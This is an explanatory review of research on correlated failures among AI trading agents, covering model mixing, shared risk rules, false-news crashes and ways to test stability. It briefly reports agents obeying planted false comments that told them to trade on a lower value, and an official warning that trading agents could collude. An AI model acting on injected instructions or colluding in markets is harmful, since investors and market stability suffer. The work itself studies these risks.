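*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross et al.) estimated this floor for language models that trade. A single model's variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The table shows the variance of the average.

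| Agents | If errors were independent | With a correlation of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the first few agents. A hundred of them do about as well as two independent agents would.

The correlation of 0.48 is between different models, so the floor is the variance that remains after mixing them. With a hundred copies of one model that always gave the same answer, the variance would stay at 0.021. By this estimate, mixing models halves the variance. If the models were independent, a hundred of them would reduce it by 99%.

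### Do better models think more alike?

To get these figures, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which differed in the gap between price and fundamental value, recent price moves, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers averaged each model's five replies to a scenario, then subtracted the part of its trades that responded to the gap between price and value. They compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

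The higher a pair's average score on general capability tests, the more its remaining trades were correlated. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures.

The result for providers is the weaker of these findings. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven models came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, which is too few to show much about the effect of sharing one.

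The researchers acknowledge that what was left of the trades is also not necessarily error. If analysts' opinions contain useful information, two good models should both respond to them. Averaging five replies also removes some of each model's randomness, so individual replies are probably less correlated than these averages.

Studies that score answers as right or wrong also find that different models make some of the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* cites work by Kim and others on more than 350 language models, which agreed on about 60% of incorrect answers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compares errors on 50 forecasting questions and reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten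 agents correlated at 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2.

Mixing clearly helps in that comparison, but ten agents still provide far fewer than ten independent opinions. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), an audit that counts providers or model families can likewise overstate how diverse a system is. A better audit would measure how the models behave and check whether this predicts when they fail together.

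### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Correlated trades can be useful if they are correct. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed the stock's fundamental value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Over 100 rounds, this value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The models saw a noisy estimate of it.

In markets without random traders, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller with models that traded more aggressively in response to it. But random traders are an easy benchmark to beat, because they trade without any information about the stock's value.

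The researchers then gave every agent the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. If the true value jumps to 120 while the price is still 100, an agent that trusts the stated value buys, but one that believes the comments values the stock at about 94 and sells. That selling keeps the price from rising to the true value.

With only language models in the market, the average gap was now five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Haiku traded in the right direction 54% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 68%. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did so only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. When the comments pointed in different directions instead, every order from all three models pushed the price in the right direction.

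The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment tests obedience as well as judgement. It used only three seeds per setting. Still, it shows how agents that steady a market when their information is sound can destabilise it when they share a false belief.

### What would mixing remove?

Each of these markets contained only one family of language models at a time, so they don't show how a mixture would have behaved. Ross and colleagues address mixtures only in theory, in an appendix that divides the variance of an agent's remaining trades into three parts:

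- **Family:** what the agent shares with others from the same model family.
- **Everyone:** what it shares with all agents in the market.
- **Individual:** what it shares with nobody.

In a very large population, the individual part averages out. If the population is split equally between k families, the family part shrinks to 1/k of its size, while the part that everyone shares stays the same:

floor = everyone + family/k

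With invented values of 0.3 for the family part and 0.2 for the part all agents share, the floor is 0.5 with one family and 0.3 with three, a reduction of 40%. If a false story reaches all the agents and raises the part they all share to 2, going from one family to three lowers the floor only from 2.3 to 2.1, or by 9%. Mixing models still removes the same amount of variance, but that amount is now a small part of the total.

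The agents' similarities may have little to do with AI. In the market of Ross and colleagues, the largest source of similarity in the agents' trades was their identical starting portfolios. Agents ran out of cash or shares at about the same time, whichever model they used. Giving them different budgets might therefore have reduced the similarity more than giving them different models.

### One headline, three models

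In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested a mixture of three real models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They recorded how the models traded in various market situations, then simulated agents that bought and sold with the same probabilities as the models. Each agent held 300 shares of a stock worth $100 and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought the stock when it fell below its value.

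A false headline about the company then reached nearly all the agents. Wang and Saxena counted it as a crash if the price fell to at least 5% below the stock's value within the hour.

| Population | Crashes with 200 agents | Crashes with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek only | 92% | 100% |
| All three models | 92% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, with five investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, with different decision intervals | 0% | 13% |

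The mixture was no safer than DeepSeek alone, because all three models usually responded to the headline by selling. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, and they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Giving the agents different decision intervals helped much more than mixing models, because it spread the sales out and gave other traders more time to buy. Even with different intervals, 600 agents crashed the market in 97% of runs.

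Mixing worked better against a different shock. Wang and Saxena had an outside seller start a crash, which took the price 9.2% below its value when no AI agents were present. The fall was 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, because they often sold once they were losing money. It was 10.8% with Gemini and still 9.2% with Luna, which didn't react to price changes alone. It was 12.8% with the mixed population, close to the three models' average of 12.4%.

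The same three models can therefore behave differently from one another in one situation and almost identically in another. Their responses also depended on which false story they read. When Wang and Saxena tried two false reports from the past, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, but Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually noting that the report needed confirmation. Testing a mixture under only one kind of news could easily make that mixture look safer or riskier than it is.

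The market's built-in protection didn't help much. US exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. In the single-model markets with 200 or 400 agents, the headline never triggered this pause in 300 runs, because the price fell over several minutes and the average fell with it. With 400 agents, a faster automatic halt that froze the agents' orders after the first sharp decline reduced the mean price drop from about 9.6% to 1.1%.

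This problem can also occur when the news is accurate. When the stock's true value dropped by 8%, 400 agents correctly judged that it was worth less, but they all sold at once and pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1% below the new value.

These numbers depend on the size of the market. Two hundred agents held a total of 60,000 shares, worth $6 million, and Wang and Saxena compare this market to a thinly traded stock. Crashing a deeper market takes proportionally more agents. The agents also followed recorded probabilities instead of calling a language model for each decision, but a smaller check with live calls to Luna gave the same crash rates.

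### When agents share a rule

Different models can also fail together because their developers gave them the same rules for managing risk. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) studies this in a simulation of AI agents that manage clients' savings. In the main experiments, the agents hold 5% of a market with 20 stocks, whose underlying returns come from US data for 1990 to 2022.

Each agent forms an opinion about which stocks will do well. It shares part of that opinion with all the other agents and part only with those from the same provider. A separate automatic check then limits its risk. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become volatile, and 30% halve them after a client has lost 15%.

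Kohli measured severe sell-offs by the size of market fall that the agents cause, or exceed, in 1% of five-day periods. The table shows how much various interventions changed that figure.

| Measure | Change in severe sell-offs |
|---|---|
| Use ten providers of equal size | 0% |
| Make opinions more personal to each client | +6% |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limit the agents' trading when it becomes heavy | −35% |
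| Vary the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
| Combine the last three measures | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients. More providers didn't help because the agents' opinions mostly move money between stocks. An agent that likes one company buys its shares by selling another's, which has little effect on the market as a whole. The risk rules, however, make agents sell everything at the same time.

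This result depends heavily on how Kohli built the model. The simulated agents follow hand-written risk rules that are the same for every provider, so changing providers can't make the rules more varied. If real language models made the risk decisions, and made them differently, using more models might reduce market-wide selling.

More providers did help when only one of them made a mistake. Kohli gave agents misleadingly pessimistic information for five days and measured the largest fall in the market that resulted:

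| Who received the false information | Current provider shares | Ten equal providers |
|---|---|---|
| All providers | 1.22% | 1.28% |
| Only the largest provider, or one of the ten | 1.05% | 0.19% |

The current market shares are from September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. A more even market contains most of the damage when a single provider fails, but having more providers makes almost no difference when they all receive the same false information.

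Kohli also calculated that the agents' opinions were equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors with the providers' current shares, and would be equivalent to those of only 3.5 if no two agents used the same provider. This result doesn't independently confirm the floor that Ross and colleagues found, because Kohli took the correlation between providers from their study.

#### Measuring the danger in advance

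A supervisor can't see every agent's rules, so Kohli proposed a fragility index that needs only public prices, the agents' combined trades and an estimate of how much those trades move prices. It is proportional to

price impact × market volatility × √(variability of combined trades) / (1 − feedback)

Feedback measures how much the agents' own effect on prices leads them to trade more. When feedback is 0.5, for example, the index is twice as high as with no feedback.

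Kohli generated 240 economies with random settings and used the first half of each run to predict severe sell-offs in the second half. In 80 economies not used to fit the forecast, the index explained 56% of the variation. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and provider concentration explained none. The feedback term added nothing to the forecast, probably because feedback was weak in most of these economies.

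All 240 economies came from Kohli's model, which was also the basis for the formula. So the test shows that the index works across many versions of this model, but the index might do worse in a real market. The comparison with volatility is more broadly useful. Agents holding 15% of the market raised its annual volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%, so a supervisor watching ordinary volatility would hardly notice them.

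Their effect showed up mainly in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the 2020 market with agents holding 10% of it, the market fell 8.6 percentage points further, or 2.5 points further with the combined measures in place. In a replay of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the low point, which made the trough 1.5 points shallower.

Wang and Saxena's results also suggest that the design of a risk rule matters. When a 3% loss made their agents sell, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price falling by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limit. When the same loss only stopped an agent from trading, the agents no longer deepened the crash that the outside seller had started. Stopping trading still protects an investor from further mistakes by the agent, but it doesn't push other agents past their limits.

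### Similar forecasts or similar ways of seeing?

A supervisor could also try to measure diversity by comparing the agents' forecasts. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, argue that this could miss a shared blind spot. In their model, each agent turns the state of the market, S, into a list of features, h(S), which is its internal representation of the market. It then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

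forecast = θ · h(S)

Suppose two traders look only at recent returns and trading volume but weigh them differently, so their forecasts usually differ. If banks suddenly stop lending, neither trader can detect it from these inputs, and both are taken by surprise. Another pair might disagree just as much on an average day, but one of them watches bank lending and sees the problem.

Qiu and Han prove a limit on how far two agents' forecasts can differ on average:

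difference in forecasts ≤ C₁ × (difference in weights) + C₂ × (difference in representations)

The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on how large the weights can be and on which market conditions the average covers. Two agents with similar representations and similar weights must make similar forecasts, but agents can also reach similar forecasts from very different features.

The inequality doesn't prove that shared representations are more dangerous in a crisis. Suppose two traders use the same single feature, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. When the feature is −1, they forecast −0.5 and −0.3. When it drops to −10, they forecast −5 and −3. The gap between their forecasts has grown from 0.2 to 2, but both now expect a large fall and want to sell. Disagreement about whether to buy or sell steadies a market, but the average difference between forecasts also grows when traders disagree only about how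 much to sell.

Qiu and Han designed an experiment to test this. They would generate many populations of agents and choose two groups whose average forecast differences are within 5% of each other. One group would have similar representations and the other very different ones. Both would trade through a calm period and then a series of large shocks.

They expect the groups to behave alike in a calm market, but under stress they expect the group with similar representations to trade more in step and suffer worse crashes. They also expect the danger to rise sharply before the agents become identical. But their draft reports only the design and hypotheses, so no result yet shows that similar representations add to the risk when forecasts are equally diverse.

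### Would more diversity make markets safer?

Some evidence from real markets suggests that similarity matters most under stress. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas, 2026) examined money flowing into the stock markets of 19 emerging economies from 2000 to 2024. After US monetary shocks, herding among algorithmic funds was associated with larger outflows, but only when markets were already volatile. Faster trading alone had no comparable effect.

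The researchers' theory uses the same logic as the correlation floor. When funds make independent errors, the errors cancel and the funds together judge an economy better than any one of them could. But when they share errors, many of them can withdraw money from the same country by mistake. The data are less decisive, because the result weakens when the 2008–09 crisis is excluded and depends on how the researchers define a volatile period. Most of the data come from before the spread of language models.

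In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make a stronger case for limiting shared models. They argue mathematically that when many agents run on one foundation model (a large general model on which developers build products), adding agents can't dilute the common risk. They say monitoring can't remove it either, so they want to limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but present these as their own views, and their numerical examples are only illustrative.

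Kohli disagrees about market-wide selling, where varying risk rules helped more than varying providers. Both could be worth doing because they address different failures. Using more providers limits the damage when one model is wrong. Varying risk rules and the timing of trades helps when all the models receive the same bad news, or when they are right to sell but shouldn't all sell at once.

The Bank of England has considered risks from both similar AI models and weaknesses that different models share. In the April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*, its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, warned that AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions. If those firms then acted alike under stress, they could amplify shocks. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), participants in a February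 workshop also warned of correlated operational failures "even where the underlying AI models differ." They attributed these to speed, greater autonomy and shared dependencies.

The Bank has also begun to test the risk. In April 2026, it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations focused on herding. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden addressed the risk in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026). FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her as saying that agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers. She added that regulators would need to ask whether the system could observe and contain the agents' behaviour, as well as whether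 each firm used its models well.

Bank of England officials became more publicly concerned about AI in financial markets over about a year. In October 2025, committee member Jonathan Hall told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in these markets at the time, though herding was a possible risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility, threaten the supply of liquidity and collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

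## How should a mixed population be tested, and how far can the result be trusted?

Researchers have no standard test for whether a mixed population of AI agents is stable. According to *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), most studies of agents' behaviour run every agent on the same model, and work on mixtures has mostly measured how well they answer questions or write code. The seven-step test below is therefore a synthesis. Several studies have used one or more of its steps, but none appears to have applied all seven to one population.

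### A test in seven steps

1. Fix the measures of stability. Before the first run, the tester decides which of the four meanings of "stable" matter, sets a cut-off for each, and adds a measure of output or employment so that a stagnant economy doesn't pass. Otherwise the tester could choose whichever measure gives the most convenient answer. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared groups of language models with people in classic experiments, and published what would count as a match about three hours before the first run. It also helps to record how far agents err together. In the mixed market of Saxena and colleagues, 41% of the forecasters' average squared error came from a mistake they shared, and the rest from disagreement.

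2. Run each type of agent alone, and run the original population with no AI agents. This shows which types cause trouble without help from others. Saxena and colleagues did it for 15 models, and Emergence AI ran four single-model towns alongside its mixed one.

3. Vary the shares. Only mixtures can show how the types affect each other, and the tester needs several shares because the effect can reverse. In the economy of Brusatin and colleagues, one or two learning firms with a shared table raised volatility, while three lowered it.

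4. Add common shocks. Agents that behave differently in a quiet market may react identically to the same news. The tester should try several kinds of shock, because Wang and Saxena's mixture was no safer than DeepSeek alone after a false headline but did better against an outside seller.

5. Let the agents keep learning. A calm market of fixed policies may not stay calm once agents adapt to each other. Even the single household that Chen and colleagues trained reached its equilibrium and then drifted away. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, so for language models this step means letting agents keep their memories and replacing some models with newer versions during the run.

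6. Lengthen the runs. Some trouble takes time to develop, such as the late bubbles in the mixed market, and the town economy also looked different in longer runs. A tester could keep doubling the length until the result stops changing, although an economy can stay calm for a very long time before it breaks down.

7. Repeat the test in a second environment. This shows whether the stability comes from the population or from the rules of one market. The second environment should differ in a way that matters. For example, nobody can profit from betting against a bubble in the six-forecaster market, but traders in an auction can sell overpriced shares. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live trading benchmark, also recommends testing in several markets, because agents' results varied with what they traded.

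The steps that take the least work come first, so a tester can stop as soon as a population fails. A population that passes each step separately can still fail when the conditions are combined. For example, false news might do little harm in a calm market but cause a crash among agents that have just learned to follow a trend. The tester should therefore rerun the worst mixtures from step 3 for a long time, with shocks and learning together.

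### How many runs are enough?

Suppose bubbles form in a share r of all possible runs. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the r that makes this chance 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none with a bubble | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

Five of the calm models in the six-forecaster market had only six runs each. Judging only by the number of runs with bubbles, any of them could form bubbles in as many as 39% of runs. The prices are more informative. With Gemini-3-Flash the price was 60 in every run, well below the cut-off of 300, so its true bubble rate is probably far lower than 39%. The number of runs matters more for mixtures whose results vary from run to run.

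The mixed market produced 26 bubbles in 50 runs, which puts its true rate between about 38% and 65%. This range excludes the one-third expected from averaging the single-model results, so the extra bubbles are unlikely to be luck. Comparing two mixtures takes more runs. If their true bubble rates are one-third and 52%, a tester needs a little over 100 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

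The periods within a run don't count as separate evidence, because a single bubble affects many of them. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, which analyses thousands of language-model agents trading cryptocurrency. Positions opened on the same day share the same market, so treating every position as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow.

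They also compared agents with identical instructions, and the results still differed by about $3,500. A smaller difference between two sets of instructions would therefore not show that the instructions had an effect. A tester can measure this noise by splitting the runs of one mixture into two groups and comparing them.

Experimenters should also fix the number of runs in advance. One of Barton and colleagues' p-values (the chance of a result at least as strong if there is no real effect) went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as they collected more data. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the conclusion would have depended on when they stopped.

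### Searching for the worst mixtures

If each of six places can go to any of 15 models, and only the number of copies of each model matters, the number of possible compositions is

20! / (6! × 14!) = 38,760

Each run of the forecasting market needs 300 forecasts, so running every composition 50 times would take about 580 million forecasts. Sampling compositions evenly requires fewer forecasts but can easily miss those that are rare and dangerous. If ten compositions are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has less than a 3% chance of including any of them.

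A search can use the results of earlier runs to choose which markets to test next. For example, the tester can start with the 15 single-model markets and the 105 markets that contain three copies each of two models, then take the least stable ones and replace one agent at a time. A market with three copies each of two models has only 28 possible one-agent replacements, since the tester can remove an agent of either model and add one of any of the other 14.

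Researchers already use more systematic searches for calibration, which means adjusting a model's parameters until its results resemble real data. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, first tried settings spread across the whole range of possible parameters. They then fitted a smooth surface to the errors, which predicted how well untested settings would do, and used it to choose what to simulate next. Their method also favours settings far from any already tested. To look for bad mixtures, a tester could reverse the goal and choose the mixture with the highest

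predicted instability + γ × distance from the nearest tested mixture

where γ sets how much of the search goes into unexplored territory. This part matters because the smooth surface assumes that similar mixtures behave alike, which isn't true near a tipping point.

No single search method is best in every case. In *Optimizing the calibration of agent-based models through reinforcement learning*, Delli Gatti, Glielmo and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose among several methods during the search. The program calibrated the Assenza economy better than any of the methods did alone.

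A search for the worst result also tends to find unlucky results. Suppose 100 mixtures each form bubbles in 10% of runs, and a tester runs each mixture ten times. On average, about one mixture will form bubbles in four or more of its runs by chance. A search for the best result has the same problem, because it tends to find lucky results. The parameters that Mi and colleagues chose reduced the error by 45% on the runs used in the search, but by only 33% on new runs covering the same years. A tester should therefore rerun the worst mixtures with new random seeds before reporting how bad they are.

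### Does the simulated economy resemble a real one?

A simulated population could be unstable only because the simulated economy is unrealistic. In *ABIDES-Economist*, Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by taking the differences between households and firms from the economics literature and basing the agents' possible actions on US data, such as typical wages. They add that modellers can check a simulated economy against known regularities, such as people buying less of a good when its price rises.

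Very different models can pass the same check, as the earlier asset markets and model economies showed. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) calls this the sharpest objection to checking models against known facts. It also cites Fagiolo and Roventini's advice to choose the facts before calibrating, so that a modeller can't pick the ones that happen to fit.

A tester should calibrate the simulated people and institutions, but not the AI agents, because the agents are the actual systems being tested rather than models of something else. Rewriting their prompts until the simulated economy resembled the US economy could hide the behaviour the test is meant to find.

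Mi and colleagues show how close a simulation can come to real data. They trained neural networks on a US household survey to predict how much people spend and work, then used a model with firms, a bank and a government to turn these decisions into totals.

| Compared with real data | Result |
|---|---|
| Distribution of household consumption, 2020–2024 | 94.9% overlap |
| Distribution of hours worked, 2020–2024 | 78.0% overlap |
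| Output, consumption and capital in 2024, forecast one year ahead | All within 0.8% |
| Fall in output in 2020 | Not predicted |

The predicted distributions can match the real ones even when the predictions for individual households are wrong. The error for changes in a household's consumption was 0.88, on a scale where always predicting the average change scores 1. When incomes fell, the typical predicted cut in spending was more than twice the real one. An error like this could matter for stability, because one household's spending cut reduces another's income.

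#### Why turning points matter most

The forecasts for 2024 are accurate, but in a normal year output is close to the previous year's level. If output grows by 2.5%, a forecast of no change is only about 2.4% too low. A stability test is about the exceptional years. If there is one crash in 11 years, a model that forecasts calm every year is right ten times but is useless for predicting the crash.

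Mi and colleagues also ran their model forward from 2014 without giving it later data. Its errors for the level of output in 2020–2024 were smaller than those of a benchmark model that Gertler published in 1999, but its errors for output growth were slightly larger. Neither model predicted the drop in output in 2020.

This failure is partly excusable, because an economic model can't predict a pandemic. When the researchers imposed an 8% cut in working hours for 2020, simulated output fell by 3.3% and then grew by 5.2% in 2021 without further intervention. Actual output grew by 6.1% in 2021. Simulated consumption grew by only 3.1% that year, compared with 8.5% in reality.

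Step 4 consists of imposing a shock and watching the recovery, so this result gives some reason to trust that step. It gives much less reason to trust a simulation to show whether a crisis would start without an outside shock. In this model, wages adjust to balance the labour market, and the chosen parameters had also passed eight ten-year stability simulations. These choices are sensible for forecasting, but they may rule out the spirals of debt and unemployment that arise in the Assenza economy.

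The two models also differ on how government borrowing affects output. If the government borrows heavily in the early years, output falls by 0.5% in Gertler's model but rises by 0.1% in the newer one, while consumption rises in both. Mi and colleagues say the comparison can't establish which model is right. Whether a mixed population of AI agents is judged stable could also depend on the choice of model, which is another reason for step 7.

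### What if everyone else changes too?

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules depend on government policy. If economists estimate those rules under one policy and the government then changes it, people will behave differently, and the predictions of a model that uses the old rules may fail.

The arrival of AI agents could have the same effect. Suppose a tester fits the rules of human traders to past data, replaces a fifth of the traders with AI agents, and keeps the remaining traders' rules fixed. Real traders would notice that the market had changed. Some might learn to profit from the AI agents' mistakes and so correct prices, while others might leave, which would make prices easier to move. The test could therefore understate or overstate the market's stability.

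Dwarakanath and colleagues respond to this critique by letting households, firms, the central bank and the government all learn. Evans, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, also let the environment adapt. Their framework has two layers:

- The outer layer sets some feature of the environment, such as a tax rate.
- The agents in the inner layer observe this setting and adjust their behaviour.

The outer layer then changes the setting based on the results, and the process repeats. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond.

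Evans and colleagues used the outer layer to adjust how rational the agents were in a market like Muth's until the price distribution resembled that in an experiment with people. In another market, they used it to find transaction taxes that reduced volatility. A tester could instead use it to search for the mixture or shock that makes volatility highest, while the agents keep adapting.

The framework weakens the Lucas critique but doesn't remove it. Evans and colleagues only approximate the game's equilibrium and don't guarantee that training will converge. The simulated traders also adapt only in ways their learning method allows, and real people may adapt differently.

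### Memory, wording and assigned roles

Language models' training data may include descriptions of the experiment they are in. Saxena and colleagues gave each model the instructions and asked it to identify the study. o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 identified the experiment and its main result, and Gemini-2.5-Flash identified only the result. The other ten identified neither, and no model correctly stated how high the bubbles had risen.

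The three models that kept the price at or very near 60 are all among the five that recognised something, so their stable prices may partly reflect their training data. But o3 also recognised something and still formed a bubble in every run, so recognition alone doesn't prevent bubbles. Saxena and colleagues conclude that memory doesn't drive the models' core behaviour.

A better check is to change the experiment so that the remembered answer is no longer the best one. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of 100 points. Normally both get nothing if the second player refuses, yet people often refuse low offers. In the altered version, the second player got 40 points for refusing, and so did better by refusing any lower offer. Only one of 12 models used 40 as its cutoff, and it was the only one trained to reason. Among the others, Qwen3-32B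 refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which puts its cutoff close to the one people use in the ordinary game.

In an asset market, the tester could change the dividend so that the stock is no longer worth 60, or reverse the feedback so that following the crowd loses money. Replaying past crises is riskier. Current models have already learned how markets moved in March 2020, so asking them to trade through that month is a poor test (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

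#### Small changes in wording

Changing how instructions are presented can affect the result even when the information stays the same. Bin Tareaf ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Qwen3-14B is also one of the models that always formed bubbles in the six-forecaster market, although Bin Tareaf tested it with its reasoning mode switched off.

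Such large effects were uncommon. Presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, such as by giving agents a selfish personality or telling them to reason step by step, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. These experiments used fairly small models that ran on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models may be less sensitive.

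A tester can reword the instructions in several ways and repeat the most important runs with each version. If a market is stable when the prompt lists "buy" before "sell" and unstable when the order is reversed, neither result is a sound basis for a decision about the population.

#### Agents that don't play their part

Researchers often create a mixed population by telling agents to trade in different ways. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, tested whether agents follow such instructions. They gave 32 agents different combinations of four traits and let them trade five real stocks at 2024 prices. Every ten trading days, each agent could switch between trading on price patterns and trading on company accounts. The researchers repeated this with four models.

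| Trait | Models that showed it |
|---|---|
| Sticks with its current style after losses | 4 of 4 |
| Joins the majority | 1 of 4 |
| Switches when the other style earns more | 1 of 4 |
| Turns to company accounts when prices look wrong | 0 of 4 |

Both single successes had a p-value of 0.04. With 12 tests for the last three traits, chance alone would produce 0.6 such results on average, so these two may not be real. Agents with hand-written rules showed all four traits, so the measures seem able to detect them.

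The last trait matters for stability. Fundamentalist robots prevented long-lasting bubbles in the laboratory, but language models instructed to act as fundamentalists might not. A tester should therefore classify agents by how they trade during the run, since their instructions may describe a different population. The experiment can't show how the missing traits would affect prices, because the agents traded at historical prices they couldn't change.

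### Evidence from AI agents trading real money

For three weeks in February and March 2026, agents managed real cryptocurrency in 3,505 user-funded accounts. Every agent ran on the same Qwen model and chose among 12 small tokens. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper on these accounts, reports that people couldn't trade directly. The market was therefore close to a real-money version of step 2, with one type of agent alone.

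The agents often made similar trades at the same time. Barton and colleagues report that on 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 30% to 47% over the three weeks. Some of this increase may be due to the market's rules, which periodically eliminated the weakest token and left agents with fewer to choose from.

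The researchers also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. Many of these could be coincidences, because the accounts made about 300,000 transactions in total, or roughly 100 every ten minutes. Most trades also took place when others were trading in the opposite direction.

A second group of agents traded from June to August 2026, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Their software showed them the three tokens that had risen most, and they chose the third-ranked token about 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked one, which wasn't shown. Different models that see the same short list might therefore crowd into the same tokens. One combination of user-chosen trading style and frequency accounted for 11% of positions but 62% of forced closures, which happen when losses on borrowed money become too large. A description of a population should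 therefore cover the agents' settings and displays as well as their models.

In Alpha Arena, a contest in late 2025, six different models traded in one market for just over two weeks, each starting with $10,000 and the same prompts. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42% and 59%, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the largest loss at 63%.

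However, the contest is weak evidence about stability. It amounts to a single run, and $60,000 is probably too little to move the prices of widely traded cryptocurrencies, so the models could hardly affect one another. None of these live records shows whether a mixture of models makes prices more or less stable.

### How long does a result remain valid?

Developers have already released successors to most of the models in the mixed-market experiments, but better models don't necessarily trade better. Barton and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models 416 situations recorded from real trading, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Claude was more consistent. When the models had to trade and were given the same situation three times, Claude changed its choice in 35% of cases and the Qwen models in 90 to 95%. But the recorded prices couldn't respond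 to the agents' trades, so these results don't show how the newer models would affect a market.

An update can change how a model trades, as with the two Llama versions in the auction, so the tester has to repeat part of the search after each one. Updating one of the 15 models affects 11,628 of the 38,760 compositions, or 30%. The tester can skip the rest and start the new search with the affected compositions that were closest to instability before the update.
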